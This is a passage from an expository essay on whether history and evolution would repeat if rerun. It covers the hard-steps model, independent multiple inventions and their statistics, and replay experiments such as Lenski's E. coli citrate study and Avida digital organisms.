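and it finishes on average at $\frac{n}{n+1}$ of the way through. One step gives one half, which is about where Carter placed us, and he allowed for two at most. Later researchers estimated that Earth will become uninhabitable in only 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. That puts our arrival 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits three or four steps better.

The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues accept that all five look unique and are spread fairly evenly through time, with an average gap of about 0.84 billion years, but they doubt that any was improbable. Each may seem to have happened only once because other instances left no surviving descendants, or because the first instance prevented later ones (a priority effect). Some innovations may also have destroyed the conditions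 that allowed them, as when oxygen from photosynthesis removed the atmosphere in which life had begun. To explain the delay, Mills and colleagues propose that complex cells and animals may have evolved fairly quickly once the planet had suitable conditions, including enough oxygen. This contradicts Carter's premise that environmental conditions did not delay evolution. Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted his model.

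The economist Robin Hanson, who has done much to develop the hard-steps model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if these delays were roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left, whereas hard steps produce that pattern on average.

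The even spacing is weaker support than he suggests. Hard steps produce equal gaps only when averaged over many planets. On any single planet the steps would fall at random times, and the standard deviation of the gaps would usually be nearly as large as the average gap. The standard deviation of Earth's gaps is 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so Earth's history is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. But there are only four gaps, between five events that people selected afterwards, so this is weak evidence for either side.

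Hanson also objects that the universe looks empty. If every step up to humans is easy, something must make civilizations extremely unlikely to go on to spread visibly through space, and Mills and colleagues don't say what. They point out that astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals, but that is a weaker answer to Hanson because he has in mind civilizations visible from far away.

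Telescopes may eventually provide better evidence than either argument. Mills and colleagues predict that if there were no hard steps, Earth-like planets will commonly have atmospheres like those of Earth's past, with older planets resembling its later stages. In that case, they also expect signs of technology to be common on planets that are old enough. In Conway Morris's lonely universe, the origin of life is the only hard step. On his view, planets with life should be rare, but a good share of the old ones should have produced intelligent life.

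## Independent invention by separate people and societies

Inventors, like animals, can converge on the same solution. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other, and accounts still differ over who filed first. Sociologists use the term "multiple" for a discovery made independently by two or more people, and "singleton" for one made by only one person. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues from multiples that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

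One could claim that somebody would have invented the telephone eventually, that it would have come in about the 1870s, or that it would have had much the same design and uses. People who argue from independent inventions of the same thing often move between these claims without noticing. The evidence that an invention would have come eventually is much better than the evidence that its timing, or its design and uses, would have been similar.

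### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought that inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place and did not depend on any single inventor. For example, at least six people claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't bound to follow once railways and electric motors existed.

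By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". On this view, many discoveries were made by only one person because others working on the same problem stopped when they heard it had been solved. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for instance, wrote that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing that several others had begun to work on them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton thought discoveries became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem. He noted that people, including Engels and Einstein, had repeatedly reached this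 idea independently.

Hadamard's case is real, and there must be many like it. But if every singleton counts as an interrupted multiple, no singleton can be evidence against Merton's view. Lists of multiples, like the lists of convergent animals, include only the successes, so they can't show how common multiples are.

### Independent of what?

A formula from wartime physics shows how much depends on the words "independent" and "the same". When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split others. Physicists who wanted to know whether this chain reaction would keep going in a reactor used the four-factor formula:

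$$k = \eta\,\varepsilon\,p\,f.$$

Here $k$ is the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before, if none leak out. The fuel releases $\eta$ neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbs, and $\varepsilon$ is a small correction for nuclei that fast neutrons split. A fraction $p$ of the neutrons escape capture by uranium while slowing down. The fuel absorbs a fraction $f$ of these, and other materials absorb the rest. If $k$ is greater than 1, the reaction grows.

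Kelly reports the historian Spencer Weart's finding that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, worked out this formula separately during the Second World War. Secrecy kept them from copying one another. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable, because if any one team had missed it, the other five would still have found it.

The teams worked independently, but they all relied on the same prewar physics. They all knew that uranium nuclei could split, because chemists in Berlin had published that result in January 1939. The six discoveries are therefore good evidence that the formula would have been found without any one of the teams, but they are no evidence of what would happen in a replay in which nobody had discovered fission by 1939.

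Most multiples have this limitation. They test only what happens when one inventor disappears and everything the inventor's contemporaries had in common stays in place. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. If Darwin had died on his voyage, Wallace would still have had the idea, but it is less clear that either of them would have had it without Malthus. Kelly thinks other naturalists would have reached the idea anyway. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier online version of his chapter, he suggested Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, but he left the name out of the book. Lamarck had a different theory of evolution and died two years before Darwin sailed.

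The six formulas matched only in broad outline. Weart found that the teams used different notation, stressed different factors and made different assumptions. Four teams mostly ignored the formula as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb. Kelly accepts this, and says that the abstract formula was inevitable but its particular expression was not. He takes the same view of light bulbs. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and Kelly thinks the electric bulb was inevitable, but that it did not have to be a tungsten coil in an oval bulb.

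Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tried to apply explicit standards to about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He looked for rivals to each and tried to exclude copies. For example, Thomas Hancock vulcanized rubber only after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and Peter Durand's English patent for preserving food apparently just covered Nicolas Appert's process. But Potter counted a 1926 patent for something like a transistor, although its inventor almost certainly could not have built a working one from the materials then available.

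In 105 of the 190 cases (55%), somebody else had at least described or attempted a version that might have worked. In 72 (38%), a rival succeeded or nearly did. The share of multiples therefore depends on how close a match has to be. Potter admits that he often could not tell whether two efforts were independent, and that he generally trusted historians who said they were. His list is still better evidence than the older ones, because he chose the inventions first and looked for rivals afterwards.

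### How luck produces multiples

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that frequent multiples don't show that discoveries are inevitable. He used a model that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had suggested. Suppose that many people might make a particular discovery, that each has only a small chance of doing so, and that they don't affect one another. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is $\mu$ discoverers per possible discovery, the probability that exactly $k$ people make it is

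$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

With an average of one discoverer each, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three, and 2% have four or more. Multiples are 26% of all possible discoveries but 42% of those that anyone makes. A historian in this world could compile a long list of multiples without learning that more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

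Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, that the model predicted almost all the variation in the numbers of discoverers in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that many possible discoveries end as "total failures" and that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. The following year he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the idea that discoveries express the spirit of their time, and then by individual genius.

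Kelly draws almost the opposite conclusion from Simonton's pooled data, which he puts at 1,546 cases. He reasons that if a Poisson curve fits, then who finds what is essentially random, so inventors are interchangeable and the invention just had to happen. The curve does suggest that inventors are interchangeable. But if luck decides whether each of them succeeds, then sometimes all of them will fail. This becomes rare only if the average number of discoverers is high:

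| Average discoverers per possible discovery | Never made | Multiples among those made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

So, on this model, 95% of possible discoveries would get made only if about 84% of the actual ones were multiples. Potter's strict figure of 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers, with 41% of inventions never made. His looser figure of 55% corresponds to an average of about 1.4, with 24% never made. (Potter doesn't make this calculation, and his list of famous inventions is hardly a random sample.)

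Nobody can observe the failures, but a list of multiples shows how many have two discoverers, three, four and so on. These counts are enough to estimate the average, because the model predicts $\mu/3$ triples for every double. An average of 1 would mean one triple for every three doubles. The share of failures is then extrapolated from the Poisson curve, so the estimate is only as accurate as that curve.

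Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson curve. In each of the datasets they examined (Merton's list, 1,434 of Simonton's cases and two modern datasets), they found more discoveries with many discoverers than the curve allows. With an average of 1, the curve predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers in a list of 264 multiples. But Kelly alone mentions six inventors each of the thermometer and the electric railway, as well as the six reactor teams, and Potter adds seven discoverers of stainless steel.

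A long tail could arise because some discoveries attract far more people than others. Suppose that half the possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half 0.1, so that the overall average is still 1. Then 53% of all possible discoveries are never made, and 60% of those that are made are multiples, both higher than in the simple model. Only 15% of the popular half are missed, compared with 90% of the other half. Replacing the Poisson curve therefore need not support Kelly's argument, except for discoveries that many people already pursue.

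Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. In their largest dataset, they looked for influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without citing the old. They treated papers that had displaced the same predecessor as multiples. This only loosely tests whether the papers made the same discovery and whether they made it independently. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the double helix with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, although Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model. The measure can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the citation can hide the fact that they made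 the same breakthrough.

### How often scientists are scooped

Surveys and databases of ordinary research avoid some of these problems, because they include work that nobody else duplicated. Matt Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About 63% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of getting scooped on any one project was about 2.5%.

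Kelly considers experiences of this kind by far the strongest evidence that simultaneous invention is everywhere, and he quotes the figures for whole careers. But those figures are compatible with a rate of only 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist who had worked on 40 projects would have a 64% chance of having been scooped at least once ($1 - 0.975^{40}$), though on average only one of the 40 would have been scooped.

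The best data come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers usually submit each structure to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the database to find that, for 2.9% of proteins, two teams had been working on the same structure without knowing it. Their method detects some of Merton's hidden multiples, but not cases where a team heard about a rival and gave up before submitting anything.

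The rate looks even lower for patents. Until 2013, the US patent office had to decide who had invented first whenever two applicants claimed the same thing. It made 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the patents that Clancy thinks they could have come from. Kelly cites a study of priority disputes by Adam Jaffe, in which both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. But inventors are most likely to end up in such a dispute if they file at nearly the same time, so the short gaps partly reflect how the cases were selected. The 0.02% figure probably understates rivalry, since an inventor who finds out about a competitor early may never apply. Michael Bikard, who studies simultaneous discoveries, says in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit in science but not in the patent system.

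Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist abandoned an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody does so for 20 years is between $0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$ and $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. Clancy assumes that the annual chance stays constant, but notes that it might rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other things.

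Clancy thinks the higher rate may be closer to the truth for ideas that people expect to matter. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins receives almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Proteins with more than one discoverer also receive more citations, 26 over five years compared with 17 for the others. This would explain why Potter found so many multiple discoveries among famous inventions when Hill and Stein found so few among proteins. He concludes that the major advances in science and technology are robust to changes in history, but the smaller ones that branch off from them are not.

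He suggests that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But he didn't count these inventions separately, and he calls this evidence weak.

### The right time, the right form

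Some multiples occur very close together. Kelly writes that more than one person discovered how to extract aluminium by electrolysis within a month or so of each other. Other inventions arrived decades after they became possible. One example is the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves. According to Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, its scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. A replay without Townes might have produced the maser later, but it might also have produced it years earlier, since nothing physical prevented it.

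Several people often discover the same mathematical model a generation apart. *Re-inventing Willis* lists examples and counts a rediscovery only when somebody reaches the same result by the same method. One example is the Pólya urn. Andrey Markov described an urn model in 1907, 16 years before Eggenberger and Pólya did. Herbert Simon's 1955 model of how popular things become more popular reappeared in 1992 and again in 1999. These cases are strong evidence that somebody would have found each model eventually, but they also show that the discovery could easily have come decades earlier or later.

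Simonton's model fits both observations if each generation can make the discoveries that earlier ones missed. If each possible discovery has an average of one new discoverer per generation, 37% remain unmade after one generation, but only 5% after three. Much of what he counts as failure might therefore be delay. The importance of a delay depends on what else happens in the meantime.

Inventions made at nearly the same time can have very different effects. According to Kelly, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris independently invented a transistor only two months after Bell Labs did in the United States. Westinghouse saw no local market for it and closed the laboratory. France put its research money into nuclear power, while the United States modernized its telephone system and invested heavily in semiconductors. Without Bell Labs, the transistor would still have been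 invented, but it is much harder to say whether the American semiconductor industry would have developed.

### Societies that developed apart

Rival inventors usually share books, tools and teachers. People in the Old World and the Americas shared much less, because they were almost completely separated for more than ten thousand years before 1492. Kelly thinks that technology developed in the same order on isolated continents, and this is among his main evidence that its development is inevitable. Farming, states and writing all arose separately in the Old World and the Americas. This is better evidence than any pair of patents, because no shared influence, such as Malthus or a Berlin laboratory, can explain why they arose in both places.

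Independent invention mainly supports the claim that these technologies would appear sooner or later. Writing appeared in Mexico at least two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Other technologies did not develop alike. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody in the Americas built carts. Smiths in the Andes worked gold, copper and bronze, but nobody there smelted iron. Carts are of limited use without large animals to pull them, so their absence may reflect a lack of suitable animals more than luck. Fish in sulfide springs likewise converged less when their springs differed. There are also only two large cases to compare, the Americas and the Old World, and an invention with an even chance of appearing in each would appear in both one time in four.

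More recent separations were shorter and less complete, but historians have much better records of them. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study in which Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. The titles became less alike each year until the war ended, then stopped diverging but did not fully converge again. The loss of contact may have contributed to this divergence, but titles show only what scientists were working on, and the war itself gave each side different problems to solve.

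Soviet and American mathematicians were partly cut off from each other for decades. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose students, including Vladimir Arnold, developed fields in which Americans did far less. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. Yet the collapse of the Soviet Union seems to have had little effect on the total number of mathematics papers or how often they were cited. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or both sides may have found them independently. Clancy suggests testing this by taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American equivalent.

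## Rerunning evolution from the same starting point

Unlike rival inventors and island lizards, populations of bacteria can begin from identical positions. A single cell of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, divides into millions of near-perfect copies, which a biologist can use to start many separate populations. The biologist can also freeze samples of a population, then thaw them later and let the population evolve again from that point. Even Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls work of this kind "our best approximation" to rerunning the tape.

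### Two designs

In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve side by side in identical conditions. In an analytic replay, researchers restart one population from samples frozen at several points in its history and count how often a particular outcome recurs. Blount and colleagues, who describe both designs in their 2018 review, think the analytic replay comes closest to Gould's thought experiment.

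Both designs test contingency in the sense of unpredictability, because any difference between runs that share a starting point and an environment must come from chance. The analytic replay repeats this test from several points in a population's history, so it can also measure dependence on the past. Suppose a trait evolves again in none of 100 restarts from generation 10,000 but in 10 of 100 from generation 20,000. Something in between probably made the trait more likely, though still far from certain.

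### Twelve flasks

The twelve *E. coli* populations that reached such similar levels of fitness belong to the best-known parallel replay, which the American biologist Richard Lenski began from a single clone in 1988. They live in separate flasks of broth with a small amount of glucose as food, and no cells migrate between the flasks. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population, about 3 million cells, to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold. That takes between six and seven doublings ($\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$), or about 500 generations every 75 days. Researchers freeze a living sample of each population at that interval. The experiment has now passed 70,000 generations.

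The twelve populations have changed in many of the same ways. All of them have larger cells than their ancestor and grow faster on glucose. Their fitness rose quickly at first and has kept rising more slowly since. Mutations have also accumulated in many of the same genes. For example, all twelve populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, a gene that limits the supply of a molecule cells use to extract energy from food, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

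But the exact mutations rarely match, even when they affect the same gene. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, mostly because their DNA repair became faulty. Many have split into two or more types of cell that live side by side. The populations are almost equally fit on glucose, the food in their flasks, but their fitness varies considerably on other foods. Selection has therefore kept them alike mainly in their fitness on glucose, while other differences have built up.

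### The population that evolved to eat citrate

The broth also contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. Leon and colleagues trace this to a 1950 recipe whose inventors added citrate because it made penicillin more lethal in a method for isolating mutants. Other laboratories kept the recipe after they stopped using it for that purpose. *E. coli* can feed on citrate when there is no oxygen, but not in flasks open to the air, and microbiologists use this inability to help define the species. Blount writes in American Scientist that microbiologists reported only one exception of this kind in the twentieth century.

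In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, the researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others. Its bacteria had begun to eat the citrate and had multiplied several-fold. Frozen samples later showed that some cells could use citrate weakly by generation 31,500. Minnich and Hovde (2025) report in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that none of the other eleven populations evolved the ability to eat citrate in the next 20 years.

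Blount, who joined the laboratory as a graduate student the following year, considered two explanations with Lenski. One was that a single, extremely rare mutation had occurred in this population but could have occurred in any of them at any time. The other was that citrate use required several mutations, and this population had accumulated the earlier ones by chance. Under either explanation, nobody could have predicted from the start which flask would turn cloudy, or whether any would. But if earlier mutations mattered, populations restarted from late samples should evolve citrate use more often than those restarted from early ones.

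*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes the replays, which started from 270 clones taken from different points in the population's history. Blount spent most of three years testing more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, in the descendants of 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. Further tests confirmed that these clones mutated to citrate use at a higher rate than the ancestor, although such mutations were still extremely rare.

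Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 clones to find out what had changed (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012). By generation 20,000 the population had divided into three lineages, and citrate use later arose in one of them. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from that lineage had produced citrate users, compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two. The researchers inferred that at least two earlier mutations had helped citrate use evolve, one before the three lineages separated and another in the lineage where it arose.

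The mutation that allowed citrate use was a duplication of 2,933 letters of DNA. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. The duplication placed a copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. When the researchers built this arrangement into a late clone, its cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, and then grew poorly. In the experiment, the researchers would have moved the cells to fresh broth long before that. Even so, the modified cells had a 1% advantage over cells without the new arrangement. Further mutations then made citrate use efficient. Blount thinks this last stage was no longer contingent, because once cells could use citrate at all, selection favoured any mutation that helped them use it better.

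### How the path closed and reopened

The replays seemed to show that earlier mutations had made citrate use possible. Leon and colleagues tested this by inserting an active copy of the transporter gene into the ancestor and into later clones, then making each modified strain compete with an otherwise similar strain without it. The gene's effect on fitness rose and fell along the lineage that eventually succeeded:

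| Clones | Effect on fitness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step was probably slightly useful even in the ancestor, though the effect there was close to the smallest that such a competition can detect. It would still have failed to spread, because other cells were gaining much more from mutations that improved their growth on glucose. By generation 10,000, the lineage had acquired mutations that made the transporter harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect that the mutation in *nadR* was responsible. If they are right, a change that occurred in all twelve populations blocked the evolution of citrate use, and it may still be blocking it in the others.

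Adaptation to acetate seems to have made the citrate transporter useful again by generation 29,000. Cells growing quickly on glucose release acetate into the broth, and some cells in this population evolved to feed on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical pathway, so mutations that improved growth on acetate also prepared them for citrate. One mutation, in the gene *gltA*, seems to have been crucial, because the earliest citrate users become much less fit without it. Blount reports that some of the other populations had one or both of two earlier kinds of acetate mutation, but none of them also had the *gltA* mutation. Adaptation to glucose had also slowed by generation 29,000, so a gain of 2.4% was among the best available, and cells with the new trait could survive long enough to evolve better citrate use.

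This account doesn't fit the replays perfectly. Some clones from generation 20,000 produced citrate users, although the transporter was still harmful on the main lineage at about that time. The date of the change is uncertain because the replays had only 17 successes and the later study had only a few clones in each group.

Minnich and Hovde question whether the citrate case is good evidence for contingency. Other researchers have obtained efficient citrate users within eight weeks, and sometimes in less than one week, by starving *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate available. Leon and colleagues reply that starvation makes the first step useful whatever other mutations a cell carries, since cells without it cannot grow. The evolution of citrate use therefore depends less on a cell's other mutations in a starving culture than in one that receives glucose every day. The quick experiments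 show that ordinary *E. coli* can evolve the trait, but not that it was more likely to evolve in Lenski's flasks.

### Winners that started behind

An analytic replay can also show that an apparent fluke was the likely result. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) thawed a sample from generation 500 of another of the twelve populations. It contained two clones from the lineage that would later take over and two from lineages that would die out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have disappeared in about 350 more generations.

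To test whether the winners had been lucky or had more room to improve, the researchers started ten populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations. The winners' descendants finished about 2.1% fitter than the losers' on average, though not all of them were fitter than every descendant of the losers.

Both types had mutations in the gene *topA* that altered neighbouring building blocks of the same protein. The losers' mutation helped them sooner, but it cancelled the benefit of a later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, which was one of the best routes to further improvement. In the ancestor, the *spoT* mutation gave an advantage of about 9%. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 replays of the winners and in none of the 20 of the losers.

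The winners' victory was fairly robust from generation 500, even though their clones were less fit than the losers' at that point. The replays don't show how likely the two *topA* mutations were to arise. They also tested how much each clone could improve on its own, whereas in the real population the winners had to survive competition from the losers while catching up.

### Fifty-one studies

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory experiments on 17 species for their 2018 review. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 5 used analytic replays, and 14 started from populations that had already diverged (some used more than one design). Replicate populations usually improved in similar ways. Their overall fitness was most repeatable, followed by their physical traits and then their genes. When genetic changes repeated, they were more likely to affect the same gene than to be the same mutation.

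There were exceptions. In one experiment, five populations of algae evolved with extra carbon dioxide and produced two starkly different responses. In some other experiments, populations changed the same genes but ended up with different traits. The 51 studies in the review were chosen for variety and weren't combined in a formal statistical synthesis, so the review supports the general pattern but doesn't give a rate of repetition.

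Some of this pattern comes from the level of detail in the descriptions, since lists of mutations can differ in many more ways than single fitness values can. But selection still matters, because without it we would not expect all the populations to become fitter.

Repetition and dependence on the past can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports both parallelism and frequent contingency, meaning mutations that are useful largely because of earlier ones. If nearly every population acquires the earlier mutation, nearly all of them can acquire the later one too.

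More recent work on yeast fits the survey. N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, followed ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations in rich broth with little oxygen. All ten became fitter, and 19 genes acquired lasting mutations in at least two populations, more than chance would produce. Repeated adaptation appeared mostly in gene activity rather than in DNA, as expected if different mutations can have similar effects on a cell. The most common change was a shift in metabolism that made the yeast less dependent on oxygen. Budding yeast, a distant relative, had adapted to the same conditions mostly through other genes.

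### What the flasks leave out

Lenski's populations are so large that chance has less influence on them than on most animal populations. Each flask produces about 300 million new cells a day. If *E. coli* miscopies roughly one DNA letter in ten billion, any particular single-letter change will arise in a flask about once every 100 days, or about 100 times in 70,000 generations. If one copy of a useful mutation is lost, another will soon appear. In a small population, thousands of generations might pass before the mutation arose again. Citrate use was an exception because it arose so rarely. Blount and his co-authors estimated that the ancestor mutated to it fewer than 3.6 times per ten trillion cell generations, or less than once per flask in 25 years.

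The simplicity of the flasks probably makes evolution more repeatable too. *Experimental evolution reveals contrasting adaptive landscapes in lab and field environments* (2026) compares bacteria that evolved in a constant, well-mixed laboratory environment with bacteria that evolved outdoors. The laboratory populations more often changed the same few genes, while the changes in the field were spread over more of the genome. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suggest that varying conditions in space and time make such repetition less common. The citrate case also supports the link between simplicity and repeatability. A flask offers far fewer unused opportunities than a forest or a reef, but citrate was one of them. Without it, the twelve populations would have had no second food to exploit and would look much more alike than they do.

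These experiments also test only some of the processes that Gould had in mind. They show how mutation, selection and genetic drift act within populations of one species, but they provide little evidence about the survival of whole lineages, which Gould compared to a lottery in the case of the Burgess animals.

The experiments are also very short compared with the time since the Burgess animals lived. Even at one generation a year, 70,000 generations would cover about 1/7,000 of that time. Small differences may take a long time to matter, as they did in Lenski's flasks. According to Minnich and Hovde, Lenski at first believed that all twelve populations were following the same path, and changed his mind only when the citrate users appeared, about 15 years into the experiment.

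## Rerunning evolution from different histories

Because Lenski's twelve populations began as copies of one clone, they provide little evidence about contingency in the causal-dependence sense. Biologists test for this kind of contingency with what Blount and colleagues call a historical-difference experiment. In the first phase, populations acquire different histories. In the second, they all adapt to the same new environment, and researchers check whether they still differ at the end. The first phase can take place in one laboratory environment, in several, or in the wild before researchers collect the founders.

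An experiment that starts several populations from each founder measures both of Beatty's senses of contingency at once. Differences among populations that share a founder measure unpredictability, and differences between the descendants of different founders measure causal dependence on history.

### From glucose to maltose

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues published the first experiment of this kind to quantify the effect of history. They took one clone from each of the twelve *E. coli* populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations in broth with maltose, another sugar, instead of glucose.

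The analysis has three parts. Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations. Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder, and history is the variation between founders. The last two add up to the total variation in the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Var}(O) = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(O \mid S)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[O \mid S])}_{\text{history}}.$$

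This is the same split as the earlier one between unpredictability and dependence, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose that two founders have fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.0. The first one's three populations finish at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and the second one's at 1.22, 1.24 and 1.26. Average fitness has risen by 0.32, and the gap between the founders' groups has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.04. History still accounts for 60% of the remaining variation, but there is hardly any variation left. (With only three populations per founder, the averages also contain some luck, which a proper analysis subtracts.)

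The twelve clones differed greatly in fitness when first grown on maltose, because they had adapted to glucose in different ways, but their descendants soon became almost equally fit. Cell size, which was not under direct selection, depended more on history and chance. Several later experiments also found that fitness converged while genetic differences remained.

Two thousand generations is a short history, though, and Travisano and his colleagues suspected that a much longer one might have effects that even strong selection could not erase.

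### Programs that evolve

Digital organisms make it easier to test this suspicion. They are short computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space in a virtual world. In the software Avida, a program runs faster if it can perform certain logic functions, such as checking whether two inputs are both true. The first program can't perform any of them, but its descendants acquire them through mutation and selection.

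Researchers can control every condition in a simulated world and reconstruct its entire history. The computer generates its random numbers from a formula, so a run with the same starting number will repeat exactly. If researchers change only that number, they get a new run from an identical start, which is not possible with bacteria in a flask.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, started ten populations from one program of 100 instructions and let them evolve for an average of about 66,000 generations. The environment rewarded 38 logic functions. They took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 units of Avida's time. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new environments. These 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 units. One environment rewarded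 the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

A longer history had a larger effect on fitness in both environments, but its importance relative to adaptation depended on the environment. Where the old functions still counted, adaptation contributed several times as much as history after the shortest first phase, but history contributed at least as much as adaptation after the longest. Where only new functions counted, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand units of time, even after the longest first phase. The lineages from all ten original populations showed this contrast between the environments, which would happen by luck about once in 500 times ($2 \times 0.5^{10}$). Program length was under little selection and depended mostly on history and chance, as cell size had in the bacteria.

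Bundy and colleagues conclude that a deep history constrains adaptation when the old and new environments are similar, but "constrains" may be too strong. They measure adaptation by how much fitness rises in the second phase, and a population that can already perform most of the old functions has less to gain. Much of the effect of history came from differences in fitness that existed at the start of the second phase and persisted. The outcome did depend on the past, but this doesn't mean that the less fit populations could never have caught up.

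Avida is also not a model of bacteria. Its populations contained at most 3,600 programs, and at this experiment's mutation rate, about half of all copies of a 100-instruction program had at least one altered instruction ($1 - 0.993^{100}$).

### Rerunning the evolution of a protein

The histories in these experiments lasted tens of thousands of generations at most. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) worked with differences that had built up over much of the history of animals. They studied the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control when a cell destroys itself. These proteins work by binding to partners, including BID and NOXA. The human protein MCL-1 binds both strongly, while its relative BCL-2 binds only BID.

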